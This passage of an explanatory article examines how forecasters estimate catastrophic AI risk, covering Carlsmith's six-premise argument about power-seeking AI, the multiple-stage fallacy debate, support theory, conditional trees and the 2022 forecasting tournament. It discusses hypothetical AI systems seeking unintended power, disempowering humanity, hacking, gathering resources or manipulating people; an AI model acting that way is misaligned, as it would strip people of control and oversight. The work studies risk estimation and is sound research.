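The total depends considerably on the assumed 5%. It would be 3.1% if moderate progress were no more dangerous than slow progress, and 6.9% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress.

Whose weights are used matters less. The superforecasters' weights from the same survey give 4.3% and the public's give 4.7%. The survey's weights may be out of date, because it ended in February 2026. That spring, LEAP asked its experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. The research group METR had already measured 3.1 hours by May 8, before the spring survey closed. Moving half of the economists' weight on slow progress to rapid progress would raise the total to 6.1%.

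Whatever the weights, the total stays between 2% and 10%. Two people who accept these conditional forecasts can therefore differ by at most a factor of five, however much they disagree about the pace of AI. The skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 150, so most of their disagreement must be about what very capable AI would do. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts also differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less about when it would arrive.

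The 4.5% would be approximate even if every input came from the same panel, because combining medians doesn't generally give the median of the combined estimates. Suppose three experts consider just two scenarios, rapid progress and everything else.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe otherwise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
| Expert B | 10% | 60% | 1% | 6.9% |
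| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 1% | 6.9% |

Putting the medians of the first three columns into the formula gives 1.9%, but the median of the experts' own totals is 6.9%. A and B are worried for different reasons, and taking the median of each column discards both reasons. Using means doesn't solve the problem, since combining the column means gives 9.6%, while the mean of the three totals is 5.7%.

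Calculating each person's total before pooling the totals solves the problem. The institute did this when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Murphy and colleagues reported means for the scenario question because three medians need not add up to 100%.

Researchers can also ask for the overall probability directly and check it against the probabilities given for each course of progress. An expert who says 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and 15% overall has given inconsistent answers. Karger and colleagues checked their economic forecasts this way and invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them. The revisions changed the group results only slightly.

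### Experts and superforecasters, 2022 and 2026

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no superforecaster median for that event, so it doesn't show whether the gap has closed. For the smaller event, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts.

The experts' figures can be compared across the two studies. Hadshar and the institute report medians from 30 AI experts in 2022 of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. LEAP's figure is 10% even assuming rapid progress, so its experts look less worried about this century than the tournament's AI experts did, although a lot besides the state of AI changed between the two studies.

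| | 2022 tournament | LEAP Wave 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | People chosen for their knowledge of AI | Computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists |
| Effective altruism | About 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to a meetup | 28% of the first survey's experts had any tie, weighted down to 12% |
| Procedure | Months of forecasting and argument in teams | A monthly survey |
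| AI progress | Whatever each forecaster expected | Slow or rapid, as the question specified |

The change in membership could explain much of the fall. LEAP counts people as tied to effective altruism if they work on AI safety or catastrophic risks, or if their employer has received funding from the movement. The share in 2022 would probably have been well above 42% under that broad definition.

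Superforecasters' opinions about AI progress have moved too. In LEAP's first three surveys, they expected slightly less progress than experts did. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median date for the panel agreeing that AGI exists was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In 2022, Peter McCluskey's fellow superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, but such skepticism can no longer explain much of any gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts.

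The tournament's two groups still disagreed widely about extinction when they assumed that AGI would arrive, so some gap in the estimates for catastrophe probably remains. In 2022, the groups also differed more over extinction than over catastrophe, which fits the idea that superforecasters mainly doubt that an AI disaster would become large enough. Some forecasters in Wave 9 explained this doubt by saying that they expect smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who expects this can, without contradiction, give a high probability to the smaller event and a very low one to a catastrophe.

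## Splitting the question into steps

LEAP's scenarios are alternatives, so a forecaster adds their probabilities. A forecaster can also split a catastrophe into steps that must all happen, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Both methods are kinds of decomposition, replacing one hard question with several easier ones and recombining the answers. Decomposition shows people where they disagree, but it also gives whoever chooses the scenarios or steps a lot of influence over the final estimate.

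### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known decomposition of AI risk while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power nobody meant them to have will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into a series of premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones were true.

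| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
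| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He doubts the second premise, for example, because collections of specialized tools might do most of the useful work without planning very far ahead. On the fourth, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to prevent trillion-dollar failures. He puts the fifth at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. He would add a percentage point or two to the total for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

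The total is very sensitive to small changes that all point the same way. Adding ten percentage points to each step, with a cap at 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7%,

or about 13%. Subtracting ten points from each step gives 1.6%. Hardly anyone could say whether the chance of strong incentives is 70%, 80% or 90%, yet doubts of that size on every step are enough for an eightfold range. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures for each premise, the total ran from about 0.1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

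In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave only a new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Raising the probability of each premise by less than ten percentage points would have been enough. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He gave no deadline or list of premises for that figure, so it isn't a direct update of the first one.

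### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each one, which made his overall chance about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but the online article *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* notes that prediction markets were giving him 75%.

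Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Silver's forecast about Trump to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. One failed forecast is weak evidence for this, since unlikely candidates do sometimes win, but the argument doesn't depend on that example.

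Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because the probability of A and B is always the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens. The mistakes are in the numbers people multiply. Yudkowsky's first complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people don't really imagine the earlier stages having happened. Silver seems to have pictured the Trump of August 2015 entering the last two stages, when he should have pictured a Trump who had just won four times.

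Estimating each step on its own can make the total probability much too low. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous technology, and that a catastrophe requires three failures. An incompetent humanity has a 90% chance of each failure and a competent one has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence of incompetence, so it raises the chance of the second to 82% and, if the second also happens, the chance of the third to 89%. The correct total is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%.

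Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Someone with no idea whether each layer will hold might give each a 50% chance of failing and multiply to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Grossi argues that the relationships between the layers make the right estimate higher.

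Another complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities, often because they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated the effect in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* If people hedge every step towards 50%, the total for an argument with n steps moves towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

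Hedging can also raise the final estimate. If the right figure for each of six steps were 10%, someone who put each at 30% would get an estimate more than 700 times too high. Avoiding extremes makes the answer too low only if each step is likely once the earlier ones have happened. Soares thinks they are, and gives Carlsmith's six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His answers to a three-premise version multiply to 77%, and he takes the difference as a sign that he hedges too.

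Finally, a catastrophe may not need every step on the list, so Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. But in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that such cases make up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would only double, to about 10%.

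### Carlsmith's replies, and the case for survival

Carlsmith takes these worries seriously but doesn't think they count against splitting in general. He points out that some events require many things to happen, and gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecaster who judged that story as a whole might well overestimate its probability, because it is easy to miss how many things a short argument depends on. If a common cause such as incompetence links the steps, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise and estimate how likely it is. He told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI may be one that can't stop it. He saw less reason to link the difficulty of controlling AI to the date when powerful systems arrive.

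He also tried shortening the argument to three premises:

- Such systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%).
- The unsafe ones disempower humanity so badly that it is an existential catastrophe (20%).

The total is again about 5%. If the number of steps determined the answer, halving it should have raised the total considerably. However, Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent, and he admits that he was already used to thinking in six premises. A better test would randomly assign people to the long or short version.

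One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that good forecasters often split questions this way, though usually into no more than about four steps. On geopolitical questions, people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and asking about each step brings their estimates down. This suggests that splitting can improve accuracy when people's initial estimates are too high, but it doesn't show that their initial estimates are too high for AI.

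Soares's strongest argument is that the estimate depends on which outcome gets split into steps. Carlsmith also restated his premises in terms of survival, so that humanity is safe if any one of six things goes well. This didn't reassure Soares, because listing six ways to survive lowers the estimate of disaster just as listing six conditions for disaster does. He suggested listing conditions for survival that must *all* hold: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people want), and competent researchers who care about safety. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

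Carlsmith replied that survival surely doesn't require all three. Researchers might solve an easy alignment problem in ten years, for example, or solve it without being especially competent. Soares raised the same objection to Carlsmith's list, that the outcome can occur without every step.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which Soares later posted as So8res (2022), gives a longer list of things that have to go right. He calls disaster "disjunctive" because he thinks any one of many failures could cause it. At least one leading company would need enough time to make its system safe, its managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and its staff would have to avoid leaking the technology to less careful rivals. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

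Soares concedes that his conditions are correlated too, since a civilization that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Adding conditions therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. His 90% comes mainly from his low opinion of that competence, for which he cites governments' response to COVID-19 as evidence. A skeptic could accept every item on his list and still disagree with the 90%. Titotal, replying below the post, noticed that the list also leaves out a condition, because Soares assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

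### Listing the routes

Splitting the question into steps tends to lower an estimate when people treat the steps as separate conditions that must all be met. By contrast, psychologists have found that listing the different ways an event could happen tends to raise the estimate.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory in 1994. They suggested that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

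s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, spelling them out usually increases the support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Judging the two cases separately and adding the results usually increases it further:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one of their experiments, people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a given cause. One group put natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. Those add up to 73%, even though they cover the same deaths.

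The higher figure was also more accurate, since more than nine in ten American deaths had natural causes. So a list can correct for a lack of imagination, but it can also inflate a risk. Suppose a survey has separate questions about extinction through an AI-designed plague, an AI-triggered nuclear war, a machine takeover, and any other route. Someone who feels that 1% is the smallest sensible answer will give a total of at least 4%, but could have answered 1% to a single question about extinction from AI. But Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that listing unusual examples can make an event seem less likely, so a survey that listed only far-fetched ways for AI to kill everyone might get lower answers.

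Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied a related effect, partition dependence, in 2005. They argued that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories in front of them, then adjust too little for what they actually believe. Fox had earlier tested the idea with Yuval Rottenstreich, using questions about the weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes or no, and so a starting point of one half, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh. People's answers leaned towards the starting point the wording suggested. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of the subject reduced this bias, but that even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

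The AI Impacts survey fits the pattern. In 2023, the mean was 16.2% for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment and 9.0% for the worst of five outcomes. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of an equal split and the person's real belief, b, with weight w on the equal split:

50w + (1 − w)b = 16.2 and 20w + (1 − w)b = 9.0.

The solution is w = 0.24 and b ≈ 5.5%, so a pull of about one quarter towards an equal split would be enough to explain the whole gap. This fit doesn't test the theory, because two unknowns can usually be made to fit two numbers, and the two questions describe slightly different events. The pull also can't be equally strong for everyone, because then nobody would have put the worst of the five outcomes below 4.8%, and many researchers did.

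Both effects depend a lot on the choices of the person who writes the questions. Researchers could measure them for AI by asking randomly chosen groups about the same catastrophe, with one group getting a single question, another a series of steps, and a third a list of routes.

### What other people gave for the six premises

Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's report to reviewers and asked for their own probabilities. Twelve gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also tried the exercise in his Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, then decided about 4% was better.

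In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters nearly the same questions, plus one about the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares the superforecasters' pooled answers with those of Carlsmith and two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
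|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

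Splitting the question helps here by breaking a very large disagreement into smaller ones. Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's products differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but their estimates for any one premise differ by no more than a factor of five. They disagree most about how hard it is to build safe systems, so that would be the best premise for them to debate first.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their estimates for these multiply to a 42% chance that the world will have powerful systems that people want to use and that are much easier to build unsafely than safely, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they were far more optimistic about the last three, for which their estimates multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. Faster progress in AI would therefore do little to bring the two closer together, because they disagree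 mainly about whether people would stop a misbehaving system in time and whether losing power to machines would be so bad.

That last disagreement may be partly about what the words mean. Garfinkel complained in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he wasn't sure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment. Death or imprisonment clearly counts, but he asked whether a world run by computer copies of human minds would too. Carlsmith would also count a world where machines leave people alone but take nearly all the resources. A superforecaster who pictures comfortable humans with little influence could reasonably give the sixth premise 40%, while someone who pictures mass death gives it 95%.

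Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. For eight of them, the overall estimate equals the product of those probabilities, allowing for rounding. They probably just multiplied, in which case we can't tell from the match what they would have answered without the list. The exception was Kokotajlo, who was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave some weight to people more pessimistic than himself. His overall estimate was 65%, while his steps implied 44%.

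The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their pooled answers to the steps. A critic of multiplication would predict this gap, but it could also result from pooling the answers to each step before multiplying. Good Judgment also asked about catastrophe more directly. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070, at 6%. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2200, though the extra 130 years could account for the difference from 1%.

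Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how much weight their track record deserved for forecasts several decades ahead, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

### The average and the typical case

Someone who gives a step a 40% probability may be quite unsure of that number. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates replaces each of Carlsmith's single figures with a range of possible values. A computer draws one value for each step, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible risks. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He wrote the essay for a contest whose organizers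 had treated 7% to 35% as a reasonable range.

The three-failure example shows where such low numbers come from. Suppose this time that three unrelated facts determine the chance of each failure, and that each chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are eight equally likely worlds:

| Steps at 90% | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
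| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%. But the risk is below 1% in half of the worlds, and a single high-risk world accounts for almost three quarters of the average. Spreading out the uncertainty leaves the overall probability of a catastrophe unchanged but makes the risk in a typical world lower than the average.

Bates thinks the average is misleading, and for some purposes he is right. If most of the danger comes from a few worlds, finding out whether we live in one of them is very valuable, and a single figure of 12.5% hides that. But someone who has to decide how much to spend on a precaution before finding out should still use 12.5%.

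Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean, and one forum reader asked what could justify using one across possible worlds. Bates's ranges come from different people's answers, so he has an argument for using a geometric mean to combine them, but the result is then a compromise between those people's views and doesn't show that the risk is probably low.

Another problem with drawing each step separately is that it can combine Garfinkel's view of when powerful AI will arrive with Kokotajlo's view of what happens afterwards, even though people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. In the three-failure example, a single common cause raises the average from 12.5% to 36.5%. Carlsmith had also tried sampling from ranges and warned that it misses some of these correlations.

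Readers also objected that Bates varies the numbers but keeps the six steps fixed. If the list of steps is wrong, the true uncertainty is wider, and one critic thought that allowing for this would raise the risk substantially. Changing the steps could also lower the risk. A later analysis allowed for alignment being solved either before or after dangerous AI becomes possible, instead of assuming a fixed order, and the estimated risk fell by about a third.

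### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried splitting the question with a conditional tree, which is built from cruxes. Extinction doesn't strictly require any of these cruxes, whereas the steps in Carlsmith's argument are meant to be necessary for the catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute made a tree for AI extinction by 2100, with the same threshold of 5,000 people as in the 2022 tournament.

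The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability significantly. In some cases, the interviewee assumed that an earlier event in the tree had already happened. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

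One question, for example, asks whether AI systems will cause certain large losses of civil rights or access by 2030. Such losses include preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for more than a year. Another question asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million and has been hacking, gathering resources or manipulating people.

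Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own probability of extinction would change either way. Their answers had to fit together. If a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, gives a crux a 20% chance, and would go up to 3% on seeing it happen, she has to go down to 0.5% if it doesn't, because

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

This check makes a tree harder to manipulate than a list of steps. The forecaster gives an overall estimate first, and adding another crux doesn't automatically push that estimate towards zero. The branch probabilities are still guesses, and the wording can influence them like any others.

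The institute ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change an estimate. It compared 13 of them with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but there were so few forecasters that the difference could easily be due to chance.

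Popular platform questions are fairly easy to beat, because people mostly choose them for being interesting in themselves, not as clues about extinction. Even the best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. So the superforecasters expected even the most useful early warning to leave most of their uncertainty in place.

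The method also showed that superforecasters and experts would watch for different things. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts, whose average estimate of the probability of extinction was 17%, also valued questions about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues put little weight on this difference. The groups were small, and because the experts were all highly concerned while the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, they can't tell whether expertise or prior worry explains it.

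The process was expensive, and the researchers suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. They also don't yet know whether the forecasters will change their minds as predicted. A skeptic who promises to triple an estimate after an AI disaster may decide, when one happens, that it doesn't count. The first questions resolve in 2030, when the institute could ask the same forecasters again.

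## The 2022 forecasting tournament and how its short-range forecasts turned out

The conditional trees can't be checked until 2030, but some forecasts from an earlier project can already be checked. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included questions about both the next few years and 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did.

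Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock planned the tournament in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his own estimates of the dangers facing humanity, including a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Many people cited Ord's figures, although they were one person's opinion. Karger and Tetlock wanted to know what a large group of experts thought, and whether experts and superforecasters could change each other's minds.

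### Who took part and what they did

The title "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting program that Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project gave the title each year to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers. The tournament's organizers may have used the word more loosely, since one participant with no forecasting record believes they were classed as a superforecaster. To find experts, the organizers reviewed the publications and work history of more than 500 people who had expressed interest.

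Participants first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with every field represented on the expert teams, and revised their forecasts after comparing reasons. Next the organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each mixed team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They wrote more than five million words of explanation.

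The institute's accounts differ on the size of the two groups. Hadshar and the institute give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but their table of AI forecasts contains answers from 88 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and the dropout figures show that this version is right. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison by the AI model Claude of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes a footnote according to which 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. With the later starting numbers, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, which matches the published rates.

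Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The often-quoted 3% for extinction is the median of 29 people's answers.

### Paying people to predict each other

The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also rewarded arguments that helped other people forecast better. For dates after 2030, they used intersubjective scoring, also called reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

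Suppose the penalty is the squared distance, in percentage points, between a prediction and the group's actual median. For AI extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Ruth believes the risk is 8%, but predicts medians of 0.5% and 3.5%. Her penalty is 0.12² + 0.5², or about 0.26. Paul believes the risk is 0.3%, but predicts medians of 2% and 6%, so his penalty is 1.62² + 3², or about 11.6. Ruth wins because her predictions were closer to the medians. The calculation doesn't use either person's own belief about the risk.

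The method comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In their version, a forecaster gives a single number and earns more the closer it is to another team's median. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could therefore win by all answering 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modeling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, their best chance of matching is to do it too.

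That second assumption fails for AI extinction. The tournament's experts and superforecasters thought about the question for months, and the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of eight, so a participant could not expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

A forecaster who expects to disagree with the others also has a reason to shade her answer. Let b be her own best estimate and m the answer she expects from the others. If she gives weight α to being right and weight π to the prize, and both penalties are squared distances, her best answer is

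(α × b + π × m) / (α + π).

A forecaster who believes 10%, expects the others to answer 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer (10 + 3 × 1) / 4, or 3.25%. In the model Karger and colleagues use, caring about the prize doesn't distort answers, because each forecaster's best guess about the others is her own estimate. A larger prize then makes her work harder. But if she knows her opinion is unusual, a larger prize also moves her answer further from what she believes.

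The tournament avoided this problem by asking participants separately for their own beliefs and for their predictions of other people's answers. The drawback is that nobody earned money directly for the accuracy of their own forecast for 2100. Intersubjective scoring could reward participants for understanding how other people think, and perhaps for the reading that helped them understand it.

It also gives people little reason to use knowledge that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually contain somebody who knows the same thing. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That calculation is right, but one person's knowledge doesn't change a team's median forecast. On average five of the 50 would find the information, and they would still have to convince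 about twenty teammates, which participants in the 2022 tournament found very hard to do.

Karger and colleagues did test the method on ordinary questions. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 vaccinations, for the end of that month. They randomly told people that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, to those whose answers were closest to a panel of superforecasters, or to winners drawn by lot. On a standardized scale where lower means more accurate, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the group predicting the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. (On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better.)

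So people who try to match a skilled panel's forecasts are about as accurate as people who try to match the facts, at least when the panel is good. The superforecasters in that study scored −0.87, better than all the other groups. If the panel had been badly wrong, the people trying to match it would have won prizes for copying its mistake. Nobody knows whether a panel's forecasts about 2100 are good or badly wrong.

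### The results for AI

| Group | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| About 30 AI experts | 5% | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| The 16 superforecasters best at predicting others | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| The 5 AI experts best at predicting others | 0.5% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

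Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not gloomier about everything. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that this is the danger with the best historical data, so the groups seem to disagree where data are missing. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because AI might deliberately hunt down survivors.

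Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed far more about the consequences: the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Someone who doubts that AI could transform the economy that quickly has a reason to doubt that it could destroy humanity too.

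Independent reviewers have criticized how the organizers analyzed the data. The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research, released two reviews, including *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). *Deep Analysis* lists the main complaints, which were that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, the pooling methods were inappropriate, and the organizers had not run proper statistical tests or measured how much the answers depended on one another. The reviewers also asked whether dropout had biased the results.

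The complaint about confidence intervals matters most to readers of the headline figures. The organizers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from their participants and seeing how much the median changed. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from any cause, which was 1%, the top of the interval was only about twice the bottom. That range measures how much the result depended on which superforecasters signed up, not how uncertain each of them was, and a reader who takes it for the range of plausible risks will be far too confident. The interval is probably too narrow even as a measure of sampling luck, because participants read one another's forecasts for months and their answers were no longer independent.

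The table includes 88 superforecasters although only 72 finished, so the organizers evidently kept the answers of people who dropped out. This makes dropout less of a problem for the medians. Dropout matters more for conclusions about persuasion, since a participant who left in July had little chance to be persuaded by October.

The reviewers also worried about anchoring. The background reading for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates and surveys. Four of them gave 5%, and the other three gave 10%, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. An unsure participant would almost certainly have gathered that about 5% was a respectable answer, and the experts' 3% is close to that. But the superforecasters had the same list, and their median was below 0.5%.

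The list may also have lowered some answers. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspects that others treated Ord's 10% as the highest estimate they could respectably give. Another recalls that about an eighth of their group worked through Joseph Carlsmith's argument using their own numbers. The organizers could have measured the list's effect by hiding it from a random half of the participants.

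### Why so few people moved

The four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organizers asked a few of them again, and they mostly kept their forecasts. By contrast, according to Astral Codex Ten, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023, though some of the rise could come from new people answering the question.

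Participants had practical explanations for the stalemate. One recalled, in a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, usually waiting more than a week for comments on a forecast and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous and wrote hasty notes that were hard to follow. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A third had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted that they had ever done so in a comment thread.

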